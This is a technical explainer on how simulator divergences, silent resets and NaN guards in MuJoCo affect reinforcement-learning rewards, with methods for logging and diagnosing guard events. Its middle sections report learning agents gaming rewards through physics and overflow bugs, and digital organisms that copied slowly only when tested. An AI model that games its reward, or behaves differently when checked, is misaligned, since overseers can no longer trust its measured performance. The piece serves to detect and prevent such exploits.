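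Discounting is more troubling when a control step ends in the middle of a divergence, because it can make the net reward positive. Suppose the robot is at 40 m, a diverging simulation throws it to 100 km, and the engine resets during the next control step. The agent receives about +2 million and then −2 million. The undiscounted total is −800, as before, but the loss comes one step later and is discounted by 1%, so the discounted total is about +19,200. Any forward jump that takes the robot past the 4 km mark gives a positive result. Such jumps are possible under MuJoCo's acceleration limit, since at HalfCheetah's timestep of 10 ms, one physics step just below the limit can move a body 1,000 km.

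Terminating the episode after the first of those steps makes the problem worse, because the agent keeps the whole +2 million. The termination target r deters the agent only if r is sensible, so a guard that ends the episode should also replace the reward for the failed step, even when that reward is finite.

### What a reward spike does to the learner

HalfCheetah's observation omits the horizontal position, so the value network cannot predict the size of the spike. From identical observations, the same failure might earn −800 in one episode and +800 in another, and the network can at best estimate an average. Pardo and colleagues describe a similar problem with time limits, which they call state aliasing. When states that look the same have conflicting targets, the estimate settles between them.

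Unpredictable spikes also lower the value of ordinary states. If a silent reset happens once in 1,000 control steps, with an average displacement of 40 m, it lowers the average reward by 0.8 per step. With γ = 0.99, that lowers the value of every state by about 80, even if the agent acts well.

A single large error can also dominate an update. Networks usually learn values by minimizing the squared error between estimate and target. In a batch of 256 samples, if one has an error of 800 and the rest have errors of 1, that one sample accounts for 99.96% of the loss. The Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, reduces the sample's share to about 86%.

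PPO also passes part of the spike back to earlier actions. With common settings (γ = 0.99 and a trace parameter λ of 0.95), a spike of −800 lowers the advantage of an action ten steps earlier by about 430. If PPO then divides the advantages in a batch of 2,048 samples by their standard deviation, this one spike can shrink the ordinary advantages about fiftyfold, and the rest of the batch has almost no influence on that update.

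Reward normalization makes the effect of a reward spike last longer. Wrappers in Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3 divide each reward by the running standard deviation of the discounted return. Suppose that standard deviation is normally 10, and a spike of −800 arrives early in training. After 10,000 control steps, the standard deviation would be about 57, so ordinary rewards would be less than a fifth of their usual normalized size. After a million steps, it would fall to about 11.5. An early spike therefore distorts rewards more than a late one, because it is averaged over fewer steps.

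Stable-Baselines3 can also clip the normalized reward. This limits the spike's direct effect on the network, but the spike has already entered the running statistics. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) explain in *Return-based Scaling* that if the network learns from an unusually large reward before the statistics include it, the update could be enormous. They also warn that clipping changes the problem and can make the best policy unreachable. Their advice concerns real rewards in Atari games. A reward produced by a simulator reset carries no information worth keeping, so the environment should remove it before it reaches the statistics or the network.

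The numbers in these examples are calculated from assumed errors and returns, and real losses will depend on the algorithm. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) provides evidence that reward scale matters in general. It found that scaling the rewards more than doubled PPO's average reward on Humanoid, Walker and Hopper, but it did not test a scale distorted by spikes.

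### When the clock returns to zero

In a motion-tracking task, the agent earns reward by matching a recorded movement, such as an animal's gait, so the environment must track which pose the robot should be in at each moment. Reda and colleagues describe a common way to do this with a phase variable, 2πt/T, where t is the time and T is the length of the movement. A silent reset sets MuJoCo's clock to zero, so its effect depends on where the environment gets t.

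If t comes from the engine's clock, a reset rewinds the recording along with the robot. Suppose a clip has three seconds of easy walking followed by a jump that the agent always fails, which ends the episode. With 50 control steps per second and a reward of 1 per step for good tracking, the walking part is worth about 78 from the start. Just before the jump, little reward remains, but a silent reset is worth about 77. An agent that could trigger one every three seconds would repeat the walking and never attempt the jump. If the environment also uses the engine's clock to detect the end of the clip, it would never detect that end.

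If the environment counts control steps itself, a reset returns the robot to its default pose while the recording continues, so the two no longer match and the reward drops. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to reproduce recorded behaviour, ends an episode if the body's position, orientation or joint angles differ too much from the recording, or if the state contains a NaN. MJX has no automatic reset, but in ordinary MuJoCo the same tests would often end the episode after a silent reset. They might miss a reset if the recorded pose at that moment was close to the default.

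A third arrangement starts each episode at a random point in the recording and finds the current position by adding the engine's clock to that starting time. A silent reset sets the clock back to zero, so the recording returns to the episode's starting point, while the robot returns to the model's default pose. The agent then has to catch up with a movement already in progress from a pose that no episode starts in.

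### Failures that block part of a task

mjlab's `nan_detection` guard keeps the training data valid, but the documentation warns that it can also prevent learning. If NaNs occur when a robot grasps an object, the episode ends before the agent receives the reward for grasping, so it never learns to complete the task.

How strong this selection effect is depends on how often grasping fails. Suppose the robot earns 0.3 per step for holding its hand near the object and 1 per step once it has grasped it. With γ = 0.99, hovering forever is worth 30 and a successful grasp leads to a value of 100. Let p be the chance that an attempt produces a NaN, and suppose that every other attempt succeeds. If the guard terminates the episode, an attempt is worth

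0.3 + (1 − p) × 0.99 × 100

Hovering is worth 0.3 + 0.99 × 30, so attempting a grasp is better only if p is below 70%. Above that, the agent does best by holding its hand beside the object indefinitely. Other responses move the threshold:

| Response to a NaN | Hovering becomes better when the failure rate exceeds |
|---|---|
| Termination with a penalty of 100 | 35% |
| Termination | 70% |
| Silent reset, with the default state worth 25 | 93% |
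| Truncation, with the last valid state worth 30 | Never, unless every attempt fails |

The penalty that stopped an agent from seeking termination makes this problem worse. A silent reset sets the robot back less, because it loses only the time it needs to reach the object again. Under truncation, a failed attempt is no worse than hovering, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. But if every grasp fails, no choice of target helps, because the training data contains no successful grasp. Someone then has to fix the physics, which is why mjlab's developers advise finding the cause first.

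Discarding failed episodes creates another bias. The learner estimates the value of grasping only from attempts in which the simulation stayed stable, so an action that fails 70% of the time looks as good as one that never fails. Hard contacts are more likely to make the simulation diverge, so the remaining attempts would tend to be gentle ones, and the agent would receive no signal that hard grasps are a problem. Discarding failed episodes might be reasonable if the failures were random artefacts that a real robot would never encounter.

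Pronovost and colleagues measured a similar avoidance effect in their landing task. In one setting, the supervisor stopped the spacecraft if it descended too fast near the ground. An existing method that trains agents only to avoid stops produced policies that stayed away from the ground and never landed. Those agents received no reward for landing, so the effect was stronger than in an ordinary task, but a robot that hovers beside an object shows the same pattern.

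Pronovost and colleagues also added false alarms, which could occur anywhere in an episode. Their own method, which uses truncation and starts from a partly trained policy, succeeded 99% of the time when 20% of full-length episodes would contain a false alarm, 92% when 80% would, and 61% when 99% would. Scattered interruptions did little harm until they affected most episodes, but failures concentrated at the moment of grasping can prevent an agent from learning a task at a much lower overall rate, because they remove the same part of the task every time.

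Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, tested giving an agent more practice at the point of failure. Robots learning to navigate among obstacles normally start again elsewhere after every collision. In this study, they continued from the first collision and were reset only after the second. Each collision still counted as a termination in the learning target, with a penalty of 10. The robots reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% in at least 36.7% fewer training steps than with immediate resets. In an unfamiliar environment, their final success rate was 80%, compared with 74% with immediate resets.

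A guard could likewise give the failed action a termination target, then restore a valid state from shortly before the failure instead of starting a new episode far from the object. Too many retries would probably hurt learning. When Wang and colleagues allowed 50 collisions per episode, the robots did worse throughout training than with immediate resets, apparently because repeated, nearly identical failures filled the training data. A simulator restored to the same state and given similar actions would probably diverge again, so the guard would need to limit retries and vary the state it restores.

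## Recorded exploits of numerical errors and what guards would catch

Researchers have recorded learning programs exploiting numerical errors since the 1990s. In most of these cases, every number stayed finite and fairly small, so a check for NaN, infinity or values above MuJoCo's limit of 10¹⁰ would not have caught the error.

Many of the cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of designs, copy the best ones and vary the copies at random. The score, called fitness, plays the role of reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 stories of evolved programs that surprised their makers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added 26 from across machine learning. Both teams picked striking stories, so their collections can't show how common such exploits are.

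### Free energy from integration and collision errors

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks to swim, walk and jump in a physics simulator. He warned that creatures would "inevitably" discover and exploit any energy leak or even a round-off error. Tassa and colleagues note that some researchers call this Sims' Law.

The swimmers' fitness was their speed. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's simulator at first used a simple Euler integrator, and that some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. If the integrator was explicit Euler and a body part swings like an undamped spring, each timestep h multiplies the part's energy by 1 + (hω)², where ω is the angular frequency. With a 10 ms timestep, a part that swings once a second gains 0.4% per step, while one that swings ten times a second gains 39%, so fast twitching adds far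 more spurious energy than slow strokes. The simulated water resisted motion, which probably kept the speeds finite.

The jumpers exploited a different error, a bug in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way. The faulty contact produces a brief push, like the one on the foot inside the floor in an earlier section, and a limit of 10¹⁰ would be far too high to catch it.

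These exploits took little searching to find. Sims typically ran 50 to 100 generations of 300 creatures, or at most 30,000 trials, while a reinforcement-learning run can include millions of episodes. The exploits were also easy to see, and Sims's web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* introduces a video with outtakes of creatures that cheated in unexpected ways.

Sims's published simulator used a more accurate integrator and shortened the timestep when bodies overlapped too much. Sims also gave a fitness of zero to any creature whose parts still overlapped after a short trial simulation. This guard tests for a specific physical fault instead of an invalid number.

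Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that chose its timestep automatically. The simulator used a shorter timestep for robots with more cells because it estimated that they were less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long timestep. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, the engine pushed them out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team raised the minimum robot size, added damping at the ground and changed the timestep rule.

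The timestep rule was meant to keep the simulation stable, but it depended on the robot's body, which evolution could change. In most reinforcement-learning tasks the timestep and the body are fixed, so an agent has fewer ways to cause an error, though it can still choose movements too fast for the timestep.

### Hide-and-seek in MuJoCo

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is closer to current practice because it used reinforcement learning in MuJoCo. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams with PPO (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders earned +1 on each timestep when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. For the first 96 of each episode's 240 timesteps, neither team earned anything and the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to build a shelter from boxes and lock the ramps.

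In the best-known exploit, box surfing, the seekers learned after 380 million episodes to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The action that moves an agent applies a force to it even when it is off the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grab the box and move both itself and the box. The exploit came from the design of this action rather than from numerical error, and MuJoCo would produce the same result with a perfect integrator, although people often cite it as a physics exploit.

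Two other tricks did depend on how MuJoCo handles contacts. Dharna and colleagues describe hiders that pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle until it passed through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of similar cases, seekers also learned to run at a wall with a ramp and launch themselves upward.

Neither trick comes close to MuJoCo's limit of 10¹⁰. An agent needs a speed of 14 m/s to rise 10 m. Even if it gained all that speed in a single 2 ms physics step, its acceleration would be 7,000 m/s², less than a millionth of the limit. The ramp in the corner may never have moved fast.

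The environment had a much tighter guard of its own, which gave agents a reward of −10 if they went too far outside a square 18 m across. The rule applied only to agents, so a ramp could leave the play area without any penalty.

Rewards were a poor indicator of what the agents had learned. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to stop the surfing by locking every box. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved, and box movement increased slightly with surfing.

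Simpler engines have similar faults. DeepMind describes a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Specification Gaming Examples* traces this to the 2D engine Box2D, where overlapping legs produced phantom forces. Another creature on the list had to stay near the ceiling and was scored on its average height, but it used a physics bug to snap out of bounds. In all these cases, a guard that checks only for invalid or enormous numbers would not have stopped the exploit or hidden it.

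### Overflow that earned a perfect score

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure that brakes the drums. The score rewarded a smooth stop with little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

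Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. Lehman and colleagues confirm that the evolved software created a force too large for the simulator to store, so the value sometimes rolled over to zero. With no force recorded, the landing appeared to cause no stress and earned a perfect score.

Whether a guard would have caught this overflow depends on where it ran. A 16-bit unsigned integer holds values up to 65,535, and adding 1 to the maximum gives 0. A check for NaN or infinity after the overflow would see 0 and pass it, but a size limit applied before the number was stored would have caught the error. In standard floating-point arithmetic, an overflow would give infinity instead. A guard could detect that, and a score based on stress would rate it as the worst possible landing.

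The loophole can return when training code, such as mjlab's, replaces infinite reward terms with zero, because the penalty for a force large enough to overflow then becomes zero.

*Specification Gaming Examples* lists a more recent case from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 work, in which the simulated cheetah in MuJoCo's HalfCheetah exploited the reward for forward speed and caused an "overflow error". The algorithm was model-based, meaning it learned to predict the simulator and used those predictions to plan its actions. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* presents the cheetah as an example of simulator exploitation and mentions that the team had tuned the algorithm's settings automatically.

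AIhub's *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model based reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that a person is unlikely to find the best hyperparameters by hand because the learned model and the planner affect each other in complicated ways. But automatic tuning adds a second search on top of the agent's own. If one combination of hyperparameters leads an agent to break the simulator and collect an enormous reward, the tuner will favour that combination.

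The one-line entry does not identify which number overflowed. It was probably not a position or velocity in MuJoCo, because the engine normally resets long before those overflow. The overflow may have been in the learned model or in other code. "Overflow" may also be a loose description of a MuJoCo warning about huge values, in which case the guard did fire. In Gym's HalfCheetah tasks of that period, which ran on mujoco-py, the warning would have raised an exception by default.

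An agent can also exploit errors in a learned model of its environment. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move so that the imitated monsters never shot fireballs, a trick that would fail in the real game. A check for invalid numbers would not detect this, because a wrong prediction can consist of ordinary values.

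### Triggering a reset on purpose

The most serious worry is that an agent might learn to make the physics diverge because the reset that follows raises its return. None of the cases above fits that description, and none includes a measured rate of guard events during training, so direct evidence for this kind of exploit is missing.

There are good examples outside physics engines, in which a program learned to trigger a restart, a fallback or a crash:

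| Player | What it did | How the software or rules responded | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II agents | Left the area that the training code controlled | The game's built-in AI took over | The built-in AI fought for them |
| PlayFun, a game-playing program, in Bubble Bobble | Died | The character reappeared at its restart point | A quick way to get there |
| Simulated footballer facing a goalkeeper | Kicked the ball out of play | The goalkeeper had to throw it in | A clear shot at goal |
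| Evolved tic-tac-toe player on an unlimited board | Chose a square extremely far away | Opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed | A win by forfeit |

The StarCraft case is the closest to a silent reset. The agents were learning to win small battles, and Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that the team first thought training was going well because rewards were rising. The team discovered the trick only when they looked at the agents' behaviour. Like an engine reset, the built-in AI's takeover happened outside the learning algorithm while the agents continued to collect rewards. The team changed the rules at the boundary to stop the built-in AI from intervening.

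These triggers are easy to repeat, which makes them easier to learn. Walking out of an area or kicking a ball over a line has the same effect almost every time, whereas a numerical failure may need an unusual combination of speed, pose and contact, and a small change in the action could prevent it.

However, large training runs offer many chances to learn. Box surfing appeared after about 91 billion timesteps (380 million episodes of 240 timesteps). At the example rate used earlier, one divergence per 10 million control steps, a run of that length would contain about 9,000 divergences. The agent would learn little from them if they were scattered over unrelated states. But if most came from one type of movement, and the reset afterwards led to more reward, the agent could learn to use that movement.

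In hide-and-seek, the seekers might benefit from an engine reset, which would put every box back in its default position and could destroy a shelter that the hiders had spent 96 timesteps building. The seekers would then gain 2 points on each timestep in which they saw a hider who would otherwise have stayed hidden. None of the strategies described above used a reset this way, but Wan and colleagues' experiments in the previous section showed that agents will accept frequent resets when the penalty is small.

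### Using learning agents as testers

Tassa and colleagues looked for exploits before releasing the DeepMind Control Suite. People can test a video game by playing it, and the Atari games used in earlier research had received more than ten person-years of testing. A person can't easily play a robot with twenty motors, so the team used learning agents as testers:

1. They ran several learning algorithms on every task.
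2. If an agent found unstable physics or an unintended solution, they changed the task.
3. They repeated this until the physics seemed stable and impossible to exploit.
4. They put a task in the benchmark set only if at least one agent solved it correctly. Tasks that no agent could solve went into a separate set.

*dm_control* (2020), which describes a later version of the software, gives the same procedure. It is a sensible way to look for exploits because the testers search for reward just as later agents will. It also covers finite errors, which a numerical guard misses, provided someone looks at the solutions. Neither description reports how many tasks failed or how often the physics diverged, so the missing rate of guard events can't be obtained from them.

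The test can reveal only the exploits that the agents running it are able to find. A task that no agent can solve is especially uncertain, since nobody has seen what a successful agent does there. Stronger algorithms may also find exploits that weaker ones missed. Dharna and colleagues describe such a case in the dungeon game NetHack, where an agent had to find a character called the Oracle. The agent instead ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which sometimes made a nearby monster look like the Oracle, and the environment counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. A simulator that passed its tests in 2018 could likewise have errors that a current agent would find.

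The guard settings matter during such a test, because a task with unstable physics could pass unnoticed if the testers suppressed dm_control's physics errors.

### Does a guard remove the payoff or the evidence?

A guard could make an exploit worthless by cutting it short. A swimmer that gains energy from twitching needs time to turn that energy into distance, and a reset removes both the energy and the time. If guards work this way, silent resets are mostly harmless, because an agent gains nothing by repeating an exploit that always sends it back to the start.

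How much of the payoff disappears depends on how the task measures success. Suppose that a numerical error throws a robot a kilometre away by the end of one control step, and the engine resets during the next. For a force penalty, suppose instead that the impact and the reset happen within the same control step:

| What the task measures | What the agent keeps after a silent reset |
|---|---|
| Change in position at each control step | Nothing, apart from the effect of discounting |
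| Forward speed, with a maximum reward of 1 | At most one good control step |
| Greatest height reached in the episode | The full kilometre |
| Penalty for impact force, measured at the end of the control step | No penalty for the impact, because the engine has recomputed the forces for the default pose |

Sims's jumpers were scored on the greatest height their lowest part reached. This is a score of the third kind, so a reset after the jump would not have lowered it. The case in the last row has the same effect as Feldt's overflow. The simulator loses the number that would have shown the damage, so it records a violent impact as a gentle one.

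A guard may also hide the evidence of an exploit. Researchers found most of the exploits in this section because a score was implausibly good or a video looked wrong, and a silent reset weakens both clues. The robot is back in a normal pose by the next observation, and a video with one frame per control step may show only a brief jump. Capping the reward, as the Control Suite does, reduces the reward from an exploit but also removes the kind of suspiciously high score that alerted Feldt.

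An experiment by Batra and colleagues, which Dharna and colleagues describe, shows that a reset can hide behaviour from researchers. Batra and colleagues removed the usual height test for falls while searching for as many different ways of moving as possible. The simulated humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. The height test had ended every episode before this behaviour could develop and had removed any reward for it, so a guard can both hide a behaviour and remove the incentive to learn it. The test did not check for invalid numbers, and nothing suggests that the physics was wrong.

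The two effects are harder to separate when an exploit works at different strengths. A guard with a fixed limit penalizes only the extreme version, and training can settle on a milder one. Charles Ofria ran into a similar problem with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so the system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs and to copy quickly everywhere else.

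A robot policy can learn to exploit errors just below a guard's limit without recognizing the guard. If violent contacts trigger a reset that reduces reward, and slightly weaker ones add speed that real physics wouldn't, ordinary reward maximization favours the weaker ones. A fall in guard events during training is therefore ambiguous, because the policy may have learned to move realistically or to exploit the simulator without reaching the limit.

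## Finding and investigating guard events during training

A researcher needs a record of when guard events happen to tell whether a policy avoids or exploits them. Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks don't keep one, and MuJoCo prints a console message only for the first event of each type in an episode. A few lines of extra code can record these events, though no method captures everything.

### Warning counts and the simulation clock

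The simplest check is to read MuJoCo's array of warning counts after every control step and log any count above zero. Each engine reset leaves the count at 1 rather than adding to it, so the program should zero the counts after reading them to detect the next reset. An environment reset also clears the counts, so in Gymnasium the check belongs in a wrapper around the individual environment, inside any wrapper that starts new episodes automatically.

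The counts don't show when in the control step a reset happened, but the simulation clock does. Suppose that a control step begins at time t₀ and covers n physics steps of length h. Without a reset, the clock ends at t₀ + nh. If the last reset happened in physics step k, it ends at

(n − k + 1) × h

In the earlier HalfCheetah example, n was 5, h was 10 ms and the reset came in the third physics step, so the clock read 30 ms.

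A program that only checks whether time has run backwards can miss a reset near the start of an episode. In the first control step, the clock starts at zero and ends above zero whether or not a reset occurs. Comparing the clock with t₀ + nh (allowing for rounding) catches these cases, except for a reset in the first physics step, after which the clock is at h as usual. A faulty environment reset that writes a NaN into the starting positions causes that kind of reset, so both the clock and the counts are worth checking.

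MuJoCo's `rollout` module runs many simulations on several CPU threads and is useful for planning and for replaying recorded commands. Since version 3.1.2 (February 2024), its states have included the simulation time, which can be used to detect divergence, according to MuJoCo's changelog.

### Saving the state before the reset

MuJoCo sends its warning from inside the validity check, before the engine reset erases the simulation state. A log handler with access to the simulation's data can therefore save the positions, velocities and commands that led to the failure.

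The message contains only the severity, the text and sometimes a location in MuJoCo's source code, so the program has to track which simulation is running. Resetting the counts to zero after every control step lets the handler receive later events in the same episode.

A custom handler replaces the default console and file output unless it passes each message on to the previous handler. To stop a run at a warning, the handler can set a flag that the training program checks after the physics step. If the handler calls MuJoCo's own error function, the two will call each other forever.

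Turning off the automatic reset also preserves the invalid state. This is suitable for a short diagnostic run if the environment's termination test handles NaNs safely. But the agent no longer experiences the resets, so the run can't show whether it would have learned to use them.

### Why VecCheckNan misses silent resets

Stable-Baselines3's `VecCheckNan` wrapper checks actions, observations and rewards for NaN and infinity. The manual's example environment returns a NaN observation 1% of the time and an infinite one another 1% of the time, so the wrapper would stop the run after about 50 control steps on average.

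After a silent reset, all these values are finite. If HalfCheetah is 40 m ahead of its starting point when it resets, the wrapper receives 17 ordinary observations and a reward of −800, and passes them on. A limit on the size of the reward would work better. A good policy earns about 10 per control step, so a limit of 100 would catch any reset that happens more than 5 m from the start.

MuJoCo hides a NaN in the agent's action by setting the commands to zero, but `VecCheckNan` detects it. PyTorch's anomaly detection can then help find a NaN that arises in the network's training calculations.

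| Method | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Warning counts, set to zero after each control step | Which types of warning occurred | The number of resets in that control step and their timing |
| Clock compared with its expected value | The last reset in the control step and its physics step | A reset in the first physics step of an episode; invalid commands |
| Log handler | The warning text and, with extra code, the state before the reset | Repeats of a warning within a control step |
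| Automatic reset turned off | The invalid state | How the agent responds to resets |
| `VecCheckNan` | NaN or infinity in actions, observations and rewards | Silent resets |

### Recording the approach to a NaN

In MuJoCo Warp, a NaN stays in the state, so detecting it is easier than finding out what happened before it. mjlab's `nan_guard` keeps a short recording to help with the investigation. It is off by default, and `--enable-nan-guard True` turns it on.

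Before each physics step, `nan_guard` copies every world's positions and velocities into a rolling buffer of 100 states, along with any internal actuator states and mocap body poses the model has. After the step, it checks for NaN and infinity in the positions, velocities, accelerations, sensor readings and the stored acceleration that the contact solver starts from. At the first detection, it writes the model and the buffer to disk, for at most five failed worlds by default, and then stops recording for the rest of the run.

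mjlab's `viz-nan` viewer opens the recording. It has one slider to move through time, another to switch between worlds, and a panel that shows which worlds contain a NaN or infinity.

At a timestep of 5 ms, 100 states cover half a second. The unstable spring from the earlier sections overflows single precision after about 60 physics steps, so the recording would include about 40 states from before the instability began. A slower divergence may not fit. If the error grew by 50% at each step instead of quadrupling, overflow would take about 200 steps, and by the oldest saved state an initial error of 1 mm would already have grown to more than 10¹⁴ m. Increasing `buffer_size` makes the recording longer but uses more memory. With 4,096 worlds and 70 numbers per state, 100 states take about 115 MB.

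The recording doesn't include the motor commands, so a researcher can watch the failure but cannot rerun it from this file alone. mjlab's recorder manager, added in version 1.3.0, can log actions during a run, but the user has to write the code that stores them. If training gives each world a different mass or friction, the user should save those values too.

`nan_guard` stops after one recording, so it may capture only an early failure from an untrained policy that moves the joints almost at random. A researcher can study a trained policy's failures by resuming training from a later checkpoint with `nan_guard` enabled.

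### Checking energy

These methods would have missed most of the exploits in the previous section, because the simulated values stayed finite. Finding such errors requires checking whether the motion is physically possible.

Energy is a good place to start. MuJoCo can compute the kinetic and potential energy at every physics step if the user enables an option, and version 3.3.0 added energy sensors. A robot's motors legitimately add energy, so the useful quantity is the increase that they can't explain:

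unexplained energy = change in energy − work done by the motors

The motors' work in one physics step is roughly torque × joint speed × timestep, added up over the joints. Subtracting this work from the change in the system's mechanical energy usually gives a negative number, because friction and damping remove energy. Soft contacts can store a little energy and return it later, but a large positive number means the simulation has created energy.

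Suppose the mass on the unstable spring belongs to a robot whose motors deliver at most 1 kW. They can add at most 2.5 joules in a 2.5 ms timestep. The simulated energy rises from 0.5 to about 17 joules in the first step, so an energy check would detect the fault in that step, while MuJoCo's acceleration check takes 12 steps.

The check has to run after every physics step, so Gymnasium's tasks would need a loop that runs one step at a time. The stored energy is also slightly out of date, because MuJoCo computes it before the integrator moves the robot.

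MuJoCo had an energy error of this kind in 2026. In April, version 3.7.0 added an integration method that conserves the kinetic energy of a free-floating body when nothing pushes on it. In May, its developers reported that the method made bodies gain energy in contacts and in fluids, and disabled it in fluids. In July, they replaced it with one that slightly damps tumbling, according to MuJoCo's changelog. Logged energy can therefore change after an upgrade even if the robot and policy stay the same.

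mjlab offers two ways to catch events that begin and end within one control step. Its contact sensors can store the forces from the last few physics steps, because a reward or termination function that reads only the latest value can miss a brief collision. Since version 1.3.0, it can also evaluate a logged metric at every physics step and average the results over the control step. If the metric is 1 when a joint exceeds its real speed limit and 0 otherwise, the average is the fraction of physics steps with an impossible speed.

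### Comparing forward and inverse dynamics

MuJoCo can also check its contact calculations by comparing forward and inverse dynamics. Forward dynamics starts from the motor forces and uses an iterative solver to find the contact forces and accelerations. Inverse dynamics starts from the accelerations and calculates the forces with an exact formula. If the solver has fully converged, the two sets of forces agree.

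With the `fwdinv` option on, MuJoCo compares its forward and inverse dynamics and stores the size of the disagreement as two numbers, one for joint forces and one for forces from contacts and other constraints. A large value means that the solver stopped too early. A solver that always reaches its iteration limit probably needs a higher one. MuJoCo's developers warn that setting this limit too low when tuning for speed can make a simulation in MuJoCo Warp inaccurate or unstable.

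The comparison does not detect a timestep that is too long. The unstable spring has no contacts, so its acceleration is exact at every instant and the two calculations agree perfectly. The error comes from holding that acceleration constant for 2.5 ms.

### Testing a simulator with equations that must hold

*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) checks a simulator against several physical equations at once. A polynomial invariant is an equation that every valid state satisfies, or a quantity that stays constant during a motion. For example, cos²θ + sin²θ must equal 1 for a joint angle θ, the position of a robot's fingertip must match its joint angles and limb lengths, and the energy of a pendulum without motors or friction must stay constant.

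The method has two stages:

1. Screening measures how badly each equation fails in recordings from a trusted simulator and from the one under test. A statistical test then shows which equations fail by more in the second.
2. Attribution works out which equation the faulty simulator does obey, then varies one physical parameter at a time to explain the difference. It might find, for example, that a mass is 1.3 instead of 1.0.

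Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested this on their own versions of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and Reacher, a two-joint arm. They introduced fifteen faults: seven wrong parameters, two errors in the equations of motion, two numerical errors and four errors in the observations. They also included two healthy simulators. The table shows how many faults each test detected when both simulators started from identical states:

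| Test | No noise | Noise added to observations | Identifies the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial equations | 15 | 12 | Yes |
| Direct comparison of paired recordings | 15 | 15 | No |
| Neural-network classifier | 8 | 8 | No |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 6 | 7 | No |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 6 | 6 | No |

The last three are general tests of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. They detected 10 to 12 faults when the recordings started from different states, but each also raised a false alarm on one of the two healthy simulators. The polynomial method raised no false alarms. Without noise, it identified the right equation for all fifteen faults and the right parameter for all seven parameter faults, but with noise it identified only two of the seven parameters.

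The main benefit comes from the list of physical equations rather than the advanced algebra. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael applied an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the errors in those same equations, it identified the right equation for 14 of the 15 faults. A researcher could therefore get much of the benefit by logging how far the simulation departs from a few equations that the robot must obey.

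The study also compared 350 pairs of released versions of Gym, Gymnasium and MuJoCo's Python bindings across eleven environments. It found no change in the physics, but found a small inconsistency in Gymnasium's Reacher, where the fingertip position comes from an earlier moment than the joint angles. The error is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is far too small to affect training, and one extra forward pass removes it.

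The method produced no usable equations for Hopper or HalfCheetah, and walking with many contacts is outside its scope. These are the cases where one would most expect numerical failures. A long timestep also makes faults harder to trace. At Acrobot's standard timestep of 0.2 s, the energy drifted so much that the method could not trace even a 30% parameter error. At 0.05 s, the drift was about 850 times smaller, and the method could trace 0.1% errors.

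### A worked investigation: measuring the event rate

The following example uses invented numbers. A researcher trains a robot arm in mjlab to pick up a cube, with a 5 ms timestep and four physics steps per control step. `nan_detection` ends the episode in any world that fails. After 100 million control steps, the log shows 100 failures, or one per million. The researcher then separates them by stage of the task:

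| Stage | Control steps | Failures | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the cube | 95 million | 10 | 0.1 |
| Grasping | 5 million | 90 | 18 |

The failure rate during grasping is about 170 times the overall rate, which looks negligible. The researcher should also plot failures per attempted grasp over training. The total number of failures may rise simply because the arm reaches the cube more often, whereas a rising rate per attempt suggests that the way the arm grasps has changed.

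The researcher can then check whether the agent benefits from causing failures. `nan_detection` doesn't let the agent continue from a reset state, so with positive rewards the agent normally loses by failing. If the same task ran in ordinary MuJoCo with silent resets, the researcher could compare the value network's estimate just before each reset with the reward plus the discounted estimate just after it. If the second value is usually higher, the training signal favours the reset.

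A stronger test is to continue training from the same saved network twice, once with silent resets and once with a guard that truncates the episode and removes the failed step's reward. If the rate of guard events per grasp falls only with the truncating guard, the silent resets were probably helping to sustain the behaviour. Each version needs several runs, because counts of rare events vary a lot by chance.

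### Replaying the failure

A researcher can investigate a failure by restoring a state from shortly before it and repeating the recorded commands. In ordinary MuJoCo on a CPU, this can reproduce the failure exactly. MuJoCo's integration state contains everything the next step depends on, including the commands and the contact solver's starting accelerations, so two simulations of the same model with the same integration state give identical results.

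MuJoCo Warp did not guarantee deterministic results on a GPU as of October 2026. Its threads can add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. MuJoCo's developers track work on deterministic results in an open issue, and mjlab's developers warn that even a fixed random seed does not make a training run reproducible. MuJoCo Warp is deterministic on a CPU, but a CPU replay may still differ from the original GPU run.

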